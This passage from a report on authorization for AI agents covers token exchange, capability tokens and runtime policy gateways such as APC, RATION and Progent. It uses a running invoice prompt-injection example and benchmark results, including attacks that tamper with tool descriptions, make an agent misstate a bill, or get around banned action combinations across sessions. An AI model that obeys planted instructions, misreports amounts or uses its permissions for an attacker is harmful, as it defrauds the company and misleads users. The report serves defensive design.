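Scopes can also be too broad. A "make payments" scope covers every supplier and every amount the bank gateway will accept. Another OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests, lets the assistant request narrower permission, such as for one payment of $1,840 to one supplier.

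### Token exchange and the second hop

If the orchestrator passed its payment token to the payments sub-agent, that would again be credential sharing, and the gateway's log would attribute every transfer to the orchestrator. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, published a better method in 2020 as RFC 8693, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*.

The payments sub-agent sends two tokens to the authorization server. One comes from the orchestrator and has the clerk as its subject. The other proves the sub-agent's identity. If company policy allows the exchange, the server issues a new token for the bank gateway. Its subject is still the clerk, but an "act" (actor) field identifies the payments sub-agent, and another act field nested inside that one identifies the orchestrator.

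The server can also issue a token without identifying the actor. RFC 8693 calls this impersonation, because the gateway then can't distinguish the sub-agent from the clerk. A company that chose this option would still not know which of them was acting, even with token exchange in place.

Even a complete delegation chain restricts very little, because recording the chain does not narrow the authority that passes along it (Muruaga, 2026, *Bounded Agents*). RFC 8693 requires services to base access decisions only on the subject and the current actor, and treats earlier actors as informational. It also leaves the company to decide whether to narrow the scope at each hop.

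In the invoice attack, the chain would also omit the agent that the attacker fooled. The research sub-agent read the false bill and supplied the account number, but it never had authority over the bank account, so the chain would list only the clerk, the orchestrator and the payments sub-agent. An investigator with only the token would see three legitimate parties and a properly authorised payment.

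### The attenuation rule

Attenuation means that authority may shrink but never grow as one party passes it to another. For each hop, the rule is

rights of the receiver ⊆ rights of the giver ∩ needs of the task

A ∩ B is the set of everything that is in both A and B, and A ⊆ B means that everything in A is also in B. Suppose the finance clerk can read the invoice mailbox, a personal mailbox and the purchase orders, change supplier records, and pay approved suppliers up to $50,000 at a time.

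| Receiver | Needs of its task | Rights it may receive |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Read the invoice mailbox and purchase orders, pay approved suppliers up to $10,000, write to the ledger | Read the invoice mailbox and purchase orders, pay approved suppliers up to $10,000 |
| Research sub-agent | Read the invoice mailbox and purchase orders | Read the invoice mailbox and purchase orders |
| Payments sub-agent | Pay approved suppliers up to $10,000 | Pay approved suppliers up to $10,000 |

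The orchestrator cannot write to the ledger, because the clerk has no such right to pass on. It cannot read the clerk's personal mailbox or change supplier records, because the task requires neither. The payment limit follows the same rule if it is treated as the set of all payments up to that amount. The payments allowed under both a $50,000 limit and a $10,000 limit are those up to $10,000.

An attacker who took complete control of the research sub-agent could read invoices but not transfer money. The attacker would have to persuade another agent to make the transfer, which is how the planted instruction works.

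The rule that an agent can't delegate more authority than it has doesn't limit how often that authority is used. An agent allowed to pay up to $10,000 at a time can make twenty such payments. Delegation can also lead agents to exceed a cap on total spending. If an orchestrator has $10,000 left to spend and tells two sub-agents that they may each spend up to $10,000, neither has more authority than the orchestrator, but together they can spend $20,000. Enforcing a total cap requires a running total shared by all the agents.

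Ordinary code can compute the overlap between the permissions an orchestrator holds and those a task needs, but someone first has to list what the task needs. If the orchestrator writes that list after reading a planted instruction, it may request far more than the task requires. The rule then guarantees only that a sub-agent gets no more than the orchestrator had. A company can avoid this by fixing each task's needs in advance, for instance by job role, but then it has to predict what its agents will do.

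### Adding restrictions offline

With token exchange, the sub-agent has to contact the authorization server at each hop. Capability tokens avoid this. Like Hardy's capabilities, they both identify what the holder may do and authorise it, and in some designs the holder can add restrictions without asking the issuer. The best-known design is the macaroon, which researchers at Google and elsewhere introduced in 2014.

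A macaroon relies on HMAC, a function that combines a secret key and a text into a short code. Anyone with the key can compute the code, but nobody can feasibly work back from the code to the key. Suppose the bank gateway has a secret key k and grants the orchestrator the right to pay approved suppliers up to $10,000. The orchestrator receives the first code, s₀, and adds two restrictions:

s₀ = HMAC(k, identifier of the grant)

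s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "only invoice 2291")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "at most $1,840")

The orchestrator sends the payments sub-agent the identifier, the two restrictions and s₂, but not the earlier codes. The sub-agent can add another restriction by using s₂ as the next key. To remove the $1,840 limit, it would need s₁, which it can't recover from s₂. When the sub-agent asks for a payment, the gateway recomputes the chain from k and checks that the last code matches. It then checks the payment against every restriction.

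This convenience leaves a company with a weaker record. The gateway receives no information about a hand-over unless the agents include their names in the restrictions, whereas an authorization server processes every exchange. A basic macaroon is also a bearer token, so a thief could use it within its limits.

A restriction can help an attacker if it is based on false information. For example, if the attacker has put their own account number in the research sub-agent's report, an orchestrator that copies the number and adds "this account only" restricts the payment to the attacker's account.

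SpruceID, which sells digital credential software, asked NIST to compare OAuth delegation with capability models on security, scalability and running costs. SpruceID has a stake in the answer, but the comparison would be useful because the two approaches fail in different ways.

### Proposals for agents

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by Tobin South and colleagues, proposes extending OAuth and OpenID Connect, the login standard built on OAuth. A service would receive one token that identifies the user and another that identifies the agent and describes its properties. A third, the delegation token, would link the two and specify what the user has allowed the agent to do. A bank could then distinguish the clerk's assistant from a program that only claimed to work for the clerk.

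South and colleagues also suggested translating everyday-language instructions into structured permissions that people can review and ordinary software can enforce. This would help with writing down what a task needs, as long as the translation happens before the agent reads any outside content. The paper presents a design but does not show how well such a system would withstand attack.

The OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, found in an October 2025 white paper that current standards work reasonably well for agents inside one organisation but leave gaps when agents work unattended for long periods, cross organisational boundaries or delegate repeatedly. In its response to NIST's request for information, the OpenID Foundation (2026) said that people and agents expect fine-grained answers from identity infrastructure that is still maturing.

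Several IETF drafts cover parts of the problem. Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) covers how programs prove their identity across different systems. The Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant lets an application use an employee's company login to access another application that trusts the same login provider. Transaction Tokens carry the details of the original request through a chain of services, which NIST hopes will help narrow authority as it passes from one service to the next.

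Another draft, AIMS, deals specifically with agents. It requires the identity system to preserve information about who authorised a delegation, what the agent may do under it and when it ends, according to NHI Management Group, which specialises in identities for software. Internet drafts can change or lapse, so a company can't yet rely on these drafts as it can on RFC 8693.

MCP, the protocol that connects agents to tools, already has authorization rules. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), describes OAuth as its primary authorization method. The 2025 versions of the MCP specification require a tool server to reject any token meant for another service and forbid it to forward the token it receives. If the purchase-order tool needs data from a warehouse system, it must get a separate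 token for that system. Thakker's reason for such a rule is that a forwarded token can be stolen at every hop.

Authorization is optional in MCP, though, and these rules cover only tools that an agent reaches over the web. A tool on the clerk's own computer usually takes its credentials from local settings, where NIST finds many of the unprotected keys. MCP also lets a tool request more information from the user, a feature called elicitation. Fisher and Galluzzo warn that a tool could use it to obtain a password, and the agent could then impersonate the user. This would go against the protocol's guidance not to use elicitation for sensitive information.

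### Bounded Agents and the problem of combined permissions

*Bounded Agents* (August 2026) begins with an attack that attenuation does not stop. An agent with permission to read confidential documents and send email breaks no rule by doing either, but by doing both it can send the documents to a stranger. Muruaga, an independent researcher, therefore proposes checking each action against what the agents have already done in the same session. He calls his model the Agentic Principal Chain (APC).

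A scope in APC has four parts: the resources an agent may use (R), the types of action it may take (A), the classes of data it may handle (D), and the combinations of actions it must not perform in one session (X). When authority passes on, the system combines the giver's scope with the scope for the receiver's role:

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The first three parts can only shrink. The banned combinations accumulate because ∪ keeps everything from both sets, so any ban that applied to an orchestrator also applies to its sub-agent.

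APC also sets a budget at the start of the session that limits how far agents may delegate, how much total damage they could do, how many irreversible actions they may take, how sensitive their data may be, how they may combine domains, and how much computing they may use. Whatever the agents above a sub-agent have already used counts against its budget. Muruaga proves that the resources an agent could damage under these limits never increase from one hop to the next, though they may stay the same. The proof covers only a single chain, so two sub-agents working in parallel would still need a shared total.

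A gateway outside the model makes six checks before it lets an action through:

1. The agent has a verifiable identity in the chain.
2. The action is within the agent's scope and budget and does not complete a banned combination.
3. The request belongs to this task and this version of the policy.
4. A person has approved the exact action and its details, if the estimated impact is above a set threshold.
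5. The gateway can record the action in a log that reveals tampering.
6. The action fits the purpose declared at the start of the session.

The gateway refuses the action if any check fails or if it lacks the information to carry one out. The checks add little delay. On an otherwise idle laptop, 99 per cent took no more than 0.24 milliseconds, not counting time taken by the model or the network.

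#### How the gateway performed

Muruaga tested the gateway on 609 AgentDojo cases. His program inserted the attacker's tool call straight after the agent's first legitimate call, so the harmful call always reached the gateway and the test did not depend on attack text fooling the model.

| Type of attack | Success without APC | Success with APC |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data or money out, by environment | 75–100% | 0% |
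| Destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulating records, such as calendars or scheduled payments | 90.5% | 12.1% |

Eighteen attacks still succeeded. In 14 of them, the attacker's action was the same type as the user's task, so the gateway could not distinguish the two. The other four combined reading with deleting, a combination the policy did not ban.

The results depend heavily on that list of bans. On another benchmark, InjecAgent, the gateway stopped all 544 attempts to steal data. When Muruaga removed one banned pair, 39.9 per cent of those attempts succeeded. InjecAgent also has 510 attacks that do harm with a single action, and 60.4 per cent of those succeeded even with the full list. They stayed within the agent's permissions and needed no banned combination.

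Muruaga also designed his own attacks using full knowledge of the system. The gateway stopped 23 of the 24 variants aimed at a prohibited result. The other variant succeeded by reading the data in one session and sending it in another, which works because APC does not keep its history between sessions. This result would be more convincing if outsiders had designed the attacks. Muruaga acknowledges this, and also that his main test does not cover an attacker who adapts or spreads harmful calls over many turns.

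The protection made the agent less useful. Across 949 AgentDojo cases under attack, Claude Sonnet 4.6's completion rate for user tasks fell by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person approved the high-impact actions, and by 13.9 points when the gateway refused those actions outright. In the banking environment, the rate fell from 68.8 to 58.8 per cent with approvals and to 50.0 per cent without them.

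The invoice assistant is a hard case for APC because its job is to read outside mail and then pay money. Banning that combination would stop legitimate payments as well as the fraud. APC lets the declared purpose lift such a ban on a pair of actions, but this also allows a payment to the attacker's account, because APC doesn't check whether the details of a permitted action are harmless. Only the approval step might catch that payment, if the person compared the account number with the company's records. APC would be more effective at stopping the assistant from emailing the company's contracts to a stranger.

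### NIST's concept paper and ten tenets

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) builds example systems from commercial products and publishes instructions for copying them. In an NCCoE concept paper of February 2026, Booth and colleagues asked what such a project for agents should include. They also asked how an agent can prove its authority for a particular action, how to link its identity to a person's, and how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what the agent will need to do.

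The paper listed existing standards as the likely starting point. Besides OAuth, OpenID Connect and MCP, these included SPIFFE, which gives running programs cryptographic identities, and SCIM, which can create and remove accounts across systems. It also listed Next Generation Access Control, which represents users, resources and policies as a graph and has delegation built in. The initial project was to cover agents within companies and exclude external agents from untrusted sources.

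NCCoE received around 650 emailed responses, most with dozens of pages attached, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. Galluzzo, who leads NIST's identity programme, said standards are normally much more mature when the centre starts this kind of work. NIST has since decided to look at consumers' agents too. These are harder to address because a business has little control over a customer's agent and may be unable to tell it from the customer if they share a login.

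*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, published on 27 October by Booth, Fisher, Galluzzo and Tom Clancy of MITRE (2026), sets out ten principles. Biometric Update summarises them in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Every agent should have its own accountable identity, distinct from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should be involved when the stakes are higher. The system should keep what the agent may do separate from what it decides to try, and record the agent's actions in a tamper-evident log that the agent cannot alter.

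NIST says that "guardrails alone are insufficient" and intends organisations to combine the tenets according to the risk. For example, it recommends countering a confused deputy with delegation, least privilege, a policy separate from the agent and deterministic access decisions. In the invoice assistant, the clerk would delegate only the Friday payments, and the bank gateway would apply the company's rules regardless of how the model's reading had affected its output.

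These principles match Muruaga's design on most points, including enforcement outside the model. They are less specific than the design, because a tenet such as minimal access doesn't specify which permissions are minimal for a company's task. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet.

The NCCoE plans to publish a practice guide with architectures, build details and lessons from its laboratory. In September, it outlined a demonstration with agents that develop and deploy software. It still invites comments on a rolling basis through its project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. For now, the company with the invoice assistant must work from principles, without a finished NIST example.

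### Problems that better tokens leave open

In a long chain of delegation, access keeps narrowing only if every party follows the same rules. A company can configure its own authorization server to narrow the scope at each exchange, but it cannot make another company's server do so. If a sub-agent calls an outside service that passes on its access in full, the scope stops narrowing at that point.

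Two organisations may disagree about what a permission means. One company's "approve invoice" may authorise payment, while another's may only confirm that the goods arrived. The receiving organisation also has to establish that the person who instructed the agent may act for the company. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* reports an assessment of public digital services by Marie Eichholtzer, a specialist at the World Bank. She rated existing systems strong at authenticating the person who approves an action, partial at establishing whom an agent acts for, and weak at proving that someone may represent a company. The means to confirm that a specific action falls within the agent's authority are still "to be built".

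Eichholtzer wants each grant of authority to record who gave it, who received it and on whose behalf, which acts it permits, its limits, whether it is still valid, and whether the receiver may pass it on. A service could hold this record itself, look it up at an official source or accept a signed copy. Finland has a service that confirms online, in real time, whether one person may act for another person or an organisation. The Finnish service shows that look-ups can work where everyone recognises the same source, but private companies in different countries often don't share one.

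Stopping an agent in the middle of a task is also difficult. Many services check a token's signature and expiry themselves without contacting the issuer, so a token can keep working after the company has withdrawn it. Suppose a token lasts an hour and the company revokes it after ten minutes. An agent that makes one call per second could still make

50 × 60 = 3,000 calls

A five-minute token would cut this to at most 300. Checking every request with the issuer would almost close the gap, but it would slow each call, and a failure at the issuer would stop all the agents.

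Revoking the orchestrator's token may not stop its sub-agents. RFC 8693 does not firmly link the token submitted in an exchange to the token issued, and it lets each implementation decide whether revoking the first also revokes the second. The company may therefore have to find and revoke the payments sub-agent's token separately, and doing so would not reverse a transfer that has already gone through.

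The hardest case is an agent using a valid token for an attacker's purpose. Thakker says that neither short-lived credentials nor a proxy will stop a hijacked agent from misusing its legitimate access. In the invoice attack, the account number can be the only error, with every field of the token correct.

One remedy is to delegate a single action instead of a general permission. The article about the overeager assistant describes an employee, Emily, who wants to view a dashboard. A workflow identifies the dashboard, checks that she may request access and shows her exactly what the agent will submit. When she confirms, the workflow records the agent, her account, the dashboard and the one permitted action. The authority expires if the agent doesn't use it. An identical retry returns the original result, and a request for a different dashboard requires her to confirm again. For riskier actions,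 Emily would have to confirm with something the agent can't produce, such as a tap on a physical passkey.

This works well for Emily because she knows which dashboard she wants. The clerk probably doesn't know a supplier's account number by heart, so a confirmation screen showing the attacker's number would look normal unless it also showed that the number had changed. Having to confirm fifty bills every Friday would also encourage the careless approval that Li and colleagues warned about. Fisher and Galluzzo compare this problem to attacks that send people repeated login prompts until they press "allow".

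### Extending identity standards or replacing them

Galluzzo reports that respondents to NIST disagree over whether to develop existing standards or start afresh, and that more of them favour developing existing ones. NIST also favours this approach. Fisher and Galluzzo argue that shared passwords, permanent keys and excessive permissions are decades-old problems, and that the tools to reduce them already exist.

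The Kantara Initiative, an industry body for digital identity, had planned to extend its existing risk framework to agents but decided they needed a separate one, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*. Agents can exist for seconds, and people can copy them in large numbers. They may also gain new capabilities while their permissions stay the same, which Kantara calls "identity drift". A reader who commented on NIST's August post objected more broadly that permissions control what an agent can reach but not what it does there.

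NIST has the better case on identity itself. Short-lived credentials suit an agent that exists for seconds, and SPIFFE already provides a way to issue identities to programs. A company could use OAuth, token exchange and short expiry times today to give the invoice assistant its own identity, limits on what it can do and a way to cut off its access. Addressing the drift problem Kantara describes requires someone to review an agent's permissions when its model or tools change, which a company can do with existing standards.

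The commenter's objection is harder to answer, because OAuth has no field for what an agent read before it asked for a payment. Muruaga adds a new abstraction, a history of actions, but he builds it on top of OAuth and keeps the existing login and token systems, which seems more practical than replacing them. Whichever kind of token the company used, it would still need the missing rule about where account numbers may come from.

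## Which rules should decide what an agent may do

Besides writing the rule about account numbers, the company with the invoice assistant has to decide which agent may use which tool, how much money may leave the account in a day, and when a person should step in. Li and colleagues want at least one layer of deterministic enforcement for such rules, meaning ordinary code outside the model that allows or blocks an action whatever the model outputs. Their examples are lists of allowed and forbidden tools, limits on how often an agent may make payments or delete files, and format checks on what it passes to a tool.

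### Between the request and the action

Suppose the payments sub-agent's model generates a tool call to transfer $1,840 to a supplier's account for invoice 2291. The checking code compares the tool's name and inputs with the policy before anything reaches the bank. It then runs the tool, refuses the request, or holds it for a person to review. After a refusal, the software can add the reason to the prompt so that the agent can try another way.

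Shi, He and colleagues (2025) designed *Progent*, a system for controlling agents' privileges, to check tool calls for two reasons. Everything an agent does to the outside world goes through a tool call, and code can compare a tool call's name and typed inputs exactly, which it can't do with the model's reasoning. Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026), in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, say that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco have also chosen to check tool calls, but that this is only half the problem, because the rules must also be able to express what an organisation wants.

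In the invoice attack, the code has no definite value to compare until the agent passes the false account number to the transfer tool. That is also the last chance to stop the payment.

### Four kinds of rule for the same payment

Security engineers have several established models for writing access rules. The table applies four of them to the payment for invoice 2291.

| Model | A possible rule | Who writes it | Where it fails |
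|---|---|---|---|
| Role-based | Agents with the "supplier payments" role may transfer up to $10,000 at a time | An administrator, once per role | Any payment within the role passes, including the attacker's |
| Attribute-based | Allow the transfer if the account matches the supplier's record and the amount matches an open purchase order | Security staff, relying on whoever keeps the records | Wrong or missing records lead to wrong decisions |
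| Mandatory | No agent may make a transfer after outside mail has reached it | A central security team, whose rule neither the clerk nor the agent can change | Bills arrive as outside mail, so every payment stops |
| Risk-adaptive | Allow transfers while their total estimated risk stays under a limit | Someone able to put numbers on the risk | A theft that fits under the limit passes |

Role-based control is the easiest to maintain. If the company adds a second payments agent, it can assign the existing role without writing new rules. But companies designed roles for people and relied on a clerk's judgement to choose among the permitted payments. An agent's choice among the same payments may depend on what a stranger wrote in a bill.

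The attribute-based rule in the table would stop the invoice attack, because the account number on the false bill doesn't match the supplier's record. The rule works only if the assistant cannot edit that record. Otherwise an attacker could plant one instruction to update the supplier's details and another to pay the bill. Joshi and colleagues object that such rules match listed values. If a rule forbids agents to read medical data, someone has to list every type of record that counts as medical, and a new type stays unprotected until somebody notices. This problem affects lists of forbidden things more than lists of permitted ones. If a payment policy blocks anything unlisted, a new supplier's bill would go unpaid, and the supplier's complaint would soon reveal the missing entry.

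*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) applies mandatory control to agents through a framework called SEAgent. SEAgent keeps a graph of all the agents and tools, with a link wherever information flows from one to another. In each round, it searches the graph for forbidden patterns and blocks the call or raises a warning if it finds one. In the invoice assistant, information flows from the mail tool to the research sub-agent, then through the orchestrator and the payments sub-agent to the transfer tool. Blocking that whole path would stop legitimate payments along with the theft, as with Muruaga's banned combinations. If the rule only raised a warning, the clerk would see one for every bill.

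Risk-adaptive control treats permission as something an agent can use up. In *RATION*, Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to a 2004 report by JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government. They say few organisations adopted it, perhaps because roles worked well enough for people. Agents change this because they can take long sequences of actions at machine speed, and each action may be harmless by itself. In one of their examples, a planted log entry makes an agent restart a service repeatedly until it is effectively unavailable. The agent is authorised to restart the service, so a rule applied to each restart separately would allow them all.

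### Adding a risk budget to a role

Li and colleagues want to combine roles with a limit on accumulated risk. They did not specify a formula, but expected loss is a natural way to measure the risk of a payment. If p is the probability that the payment is wrong and a is the amount the company would lose, the expected loss is

r = p × a

A $2,000 payment with a 0.2 per cent chance of going to the wrong account has an expected loss of $4. Suppose the payments role permits such transfers and the company sets an expected-loss budget of $10. Two payments bring the total to $8, and a third would bring it to $12, so the code holds the third for a person to decide.

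The budget also catches an agent that splits a large payment to stay under an approval limit. If p is the same for every payment, one payment of $8,000 has an expected loss of $16, and so do four payments of $2,000 together.

If p never varies, however, a risk budget is only a spending limit in other units. With p at 0.2 per cent, the budget of $10 lets the agent pay out, before anyone looks,

$10 ÷ 0.002 = $5,000

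A company could write that limit directly, but the risk calculation becomes useful when it treats payments differently. A $2,000 transfer to an account the company has never used might have a 5 per cent chance of being wrong. Its expected loss would be $100, so it would go straight to a person, even if it were the first payment of the day. If the formula ignored whether the account was new, the attacker's transfer would have the same $4 expected loss as any other and would go through.

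### Where the risk numbers would come from

A company's own fraud records usually contain little data. If n trials pass without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 ÷ n, so the company would need about 1,500 payments without a fraud to show that its rate is below 0.2 per cent. At 50 payments a week, that takes 30 weeks. The result would also be based on attackers from those 30 weeks, who may not have known that the company was using an agent.

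Expert judgement is quicker but hard to check, and an attacker's text could sway a language model's estimate. Another approach lets people compete for a limited supply of risk. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a 2008 paper that proposed markets for this purpose, as well as work on roles with budgets.

The Foundation for American Innovation (2026), a US think tank, made a related proposal to NIST in a filing also titled *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*. It recommended that CAISI explore risk budgets to limit agents' cumulative exposure on long tasks, and ways to measure how far an agent drifts from its declared purpose. It reasoned that an agent can go wrong even with valid credentials and properly granted permissions, so something has to monitor the whole run. It also wanted a standard format for reporting incidents and near misses,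 including blocked attacks. Such reports could help supply the missing numbers, because many companies together would see far more attempted frauds than any one company would.

### Limits learned from past runs

Seven months after the response to NIST, Du and colleagues built a working system called RATION. Its developers include Li and the other three signatories. RATION counts several things separately and compares each with its own limit, rather than using expected loss or a single risk score.

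Some limits come from the user's request. Before the task starts, a language model reads the request and turns any stated conditions into rules. For example, a request to send a report to Alice becomes a rule that the recipient must be Alice. The model can also extract a maximum for one action or a maximum total for the whole task.

Other limits come from logs. RATION groups past requests by type of task and records which tools the agent used, how many tool calls it made, how many of those calls changed data or contacted an outside party, and how much text the model processed. It sets each threshold at the 95th percentile of normal runs, so about one normal run in twenty will exceed any given threshold.

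During the task, ordinary code checks every tool call. It blocks any call that breaks a condition from the request or uses a tool outside the category's list. If a call would exceed a threshold, the code holds it, asks the agent to reconsider, and raises that threshold by half. For example, if normal Friday runs involve at most 12 calls that change something, the code would hold the thirteenth and raise the threshold to 18, and later to 27. An agent that kept insisting could therefore get through. The developers expect a product to ask the user instead.

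Du and colleagues tested RATION on four benchmarks, including AgentDojo. On DTap, a large new benchmark whose attacks come from an automated red-teaming agent, RATION cut the attack success rate from 38.7 to 16.5 per cent. When not under attack, the agent completed 80.4 per cent of legitimate tasks, almost the same as without RATION. On the other three benchmarks, the attack success rate fell to 1.4 per cent or less.

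They also switched on the controls one group at a time. The table shows the results on the AgentDyn benchmark, which has more open-ended tasks and supplied part of AutoDojo.

| Controls switched on | Attack success rate | Utility without attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | 68.3% |
| Conditions on single actions, from the request | 22.4% | 65.0% |
| Also totals, from the request | 9.1% | 65.0% |
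| Also a list of tools for this kind of task | 5.9% | 70.0% |
| Also thresholds from past runs | 1.4% | 63.3% |

Most of the protection came from conditions the user had already stated. Adding totals more than halved the attack success rate, which supports the argument for counting across a whole task. The thresholds learned from past runs, the part closest to a risk budget, helped less. In DTap's telecom environment, the attack success rate was 6.4 per cent with or without them. The differences in utility on AgentDyn are small compared with the margin of error, about 12 percentage points either way.

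Attackers who knew how RATION worked succeeded more often. With up to 200 runs per task to refine their text, two automated attackers raised the success rate in the telecom environment from 6.4 per cent to 12.0 and 15.7 per cent. Every successful attack changed the description of a tool, which the developers had assumed nobody could tamper with. When the developers restored the original descriptions before each run and repeated the attacks, the rate fell to 1.2 per cent. In one successful attack, a user asked how much was due on an internet bill. The attacker had added a false instruction to round amounts up to the next $10. The agent looked up the right customer, found that $75.89 was due and told the user $80.00. RATION had nothing to block, because the only error was in the answer.

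The developers ran these tests themselves, and in each case the past runs came from the same benchmark as the test tasks. A real mailbox would probably be less regular. RATION would also miss the basic form of the invoice attack. A request to pay the bills that are due contains no account number to turn into a rule, the transfer tool is on the list for that kind of task, and paying the wrong account takes no more calls than paying the right one.

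### Rules that a model writes and revises

Progent, from researchers at Berkeley, Santa Barbara and the National University of Singapore, also has a language model write rules for each task, but it lets the model revise them as the agent works. Each rule allows or forbids one tool under conditions on its inputs. For example, a rule might allow the transfer tool when the amount is at most $2,000 and the account is on a given list. Progent's code applies "forbid" rules first, then "allow" rules, and blocks any call that no rule covers. A rule can also specify what happens after a refusal: stop the agent, ask the user, or return an explanation so the agent can continue.

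The policy needs to be revised during a task because the request often does not show what the task will need. Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to do whatever is on a to-do list in an email. At first, the policy allows only a search for that email. The list contains instructions to summarise recent messages and post the summary to Slack, so the model proposes adding the mail-reading and Slack tools. When the agent learns the user's Slack name, the model proposes limiting posts to that name. One of the recent messages contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If this instruction fools the model, it might propose adding the tool for sending email.

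Progent separates these cases by comparing the old and new policies. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, a revised policy P′ is a narrowing when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, checks whether the revised policy would allow any call that the old one did not. If it would, the revision is an expansion and needs approval. Otherwise it takes effect automatically. For example, limiting Slack posts to one name is a narrowing, while adding the Slack tools or the email tool is an expansion. The agent's permissions therefore cannot grow without approval, even if an attacker controls what the model proposes.

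On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o both acting as the agent and writing the policies, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent without a significant loss of utility. The first policy, based only on the user's request, cut the rate to 2.5 per cent even without revisions. The researchers had Progent approve every expansion of the policy automatically, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. The researchers also built a system with a coordinator and six specialist sub-agents. A single policy covering the whole system stopped more than 95 per cent of the attacks that had previously succeeded.

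Du and colleagues got much weaker results for Progent on newer benchmarks. On DTap, it reduced the attack success rate only from 38.7 to 31.1 per cent. On AgentDyn, the attack success rate was 2.2 per cent, but the agent completed only 6.7 per cent of legitimate tasks, compared with 68.3 per cent without a defence. Du and colleagues were presenting a rival system, RATION, and used different models, so their figures are not a neutral test of Progent. But AgentDyn's tasks depend on what the agent finds along the way, and a policy based on the request is most likely to be wrong on such tasks. In DTap's telecom environment, Progent also used 2.6 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, while RATION used 1.3 times as many.

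*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) identifies the policy itself as the underlying weakness. Progent's code enforces the policy exactly, including the mistakes people make when they write it by hand. If a model revises the policy after reading a malicious tool result, it may loosen the restrictions. The solver now catches any such loosening, but someone still has to judge whether to allow it.

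Narrowing a policy can also be unsafe. Suppose the first policy lets the payments sub-agent pay any account because the finance clerk's request did not specify one. The model reads the false bill and proposes restricting the transfer tool to the account on it. The new policy allows fewer payments, so the solver accepts it without human approval. The sub-agent can still pay the attacker but can no longer pay the real supplier. Shi and colleagues state that Progent does not defend against attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs.

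### Richer rules with less testing

Three other proposals from 2026 can express more than Progent's rules, but their developers offer much less evidence about how they perform against attacks.

Joshi and colleagues use deontic logic, the logic of what is permitted, forbidden and required. Their system, AgenticRei, adds obligations and dispensations to ordinary permissions and prohibitions. An obligation is a duty that follows from a permitted action, and a dispensation waives that duty in certain cases. In their main example, the policy bans a payments agent from making a high-value transfer alone but permits the transfer with approval from a treasury authority it names. A separate rule gives that permission priority over the ban. Once the payment is allowed, the agent must file a report with the US Treasury within 15 days, unless the payee belongs to an exempt class.

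The example addresses what the researchers call authority creep. A company might first require approval for every payment over $500, then raise the limit a little whenever the approvals seem tedious, until the agent can move large sums under rules meant for a cautious trial. In AgenticRei, the limit is part of the policy, so someone has to authorise any increase and the change is recorded. The system can also ban a whole class of data with one rule, including types added later, which addresses the researchers' objection to attribute lists.

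AgenticRei is a prototype that makes each decision in under 10 milliseconds. It only simulates checking that an approval came from the named authority, and Joshi and colleagues did not test it against attacks. The code can always record that a report is due, but it cannot make the agent file it. If the deadline passes, the system alerts a person.

In *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), who work at companies in the Volkswagen and Scania groups, concentrate on combining rules from different sources. One of their examples is an agent that audits invoices. It can compare bills with purchase orders, record exceptions and ask a specialist agent for help. Besides checking whether the user may open the audit application, the system has to determine which invoices the user may see, whether a large exception needs approval, and whether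 the specialist agent has to follow the same restrictions.

The algebra is a set of fixed operations for working this out. When one agent calls another, the stricter security profile applies. The second agent may use only the tools that both sets of rules allow, its budget can only shrink, and any approval the first agent needed still applies. This resembles attenuation, extended to approvals, budgets and records. Unusually, if an unattended agent has spent much of its budget and produced nothing, the system allows only actions that would produce something usable, such as a draft or a partial result.

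Tripathi and colleagues report that their system intervened in 94.8 per cent of events that violated policy, while completing 86.9 per cent of tasks. They measured this against their own rules for how the system should behave rather than a public attack benchmark, so the figures are not comparable with Progent's. Roughly one violation in twenty went through without an intervention, which would be a poor result for a control meant to be the last line of defence before a payment.

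*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) is about agents that change after someone has given them permission. The invoice assistant might store new instructions in its memory, gain a tool or switch to another model. The company would then be running a different agent from the one it approved. Zhang and Zhang propose that each grant of authority include a fixed ceiling, B, and a list of changes that leave the grant valid. Any other change suspends the grant until someone renews it, even if the agent's next action looks harmless.

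Below the ceiling, the agent can earn authority. If the system proposes permissions P at some moment, the agent receives

P ∩ B

The company could start the assistant at a limit of $500 per payment, raise the limit to $5,000 after 200 correct payments, and never raise it above $10,000, however well the assistant performs. Zhang and Zhang insist on a fixed ceiling because the agent may itself produce the evidence of its good performance. An attacker could wait until the assistant has paid 200 genuine bills and then send a false one. The company should therefore choose a ceiling that it could accept on the first day.

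The paper proves that the agent cannot cause effects beyond the ceiling, assuming that a monitor outside the agent's control sees every action and never underestimates what an action will do. The paper acknowledges that nothing has been measured yet. In particular, nobody knows how often ordinary updates would suspend a grant and leave the suppliers unpaid.

### OpenClaw and the missing boundary

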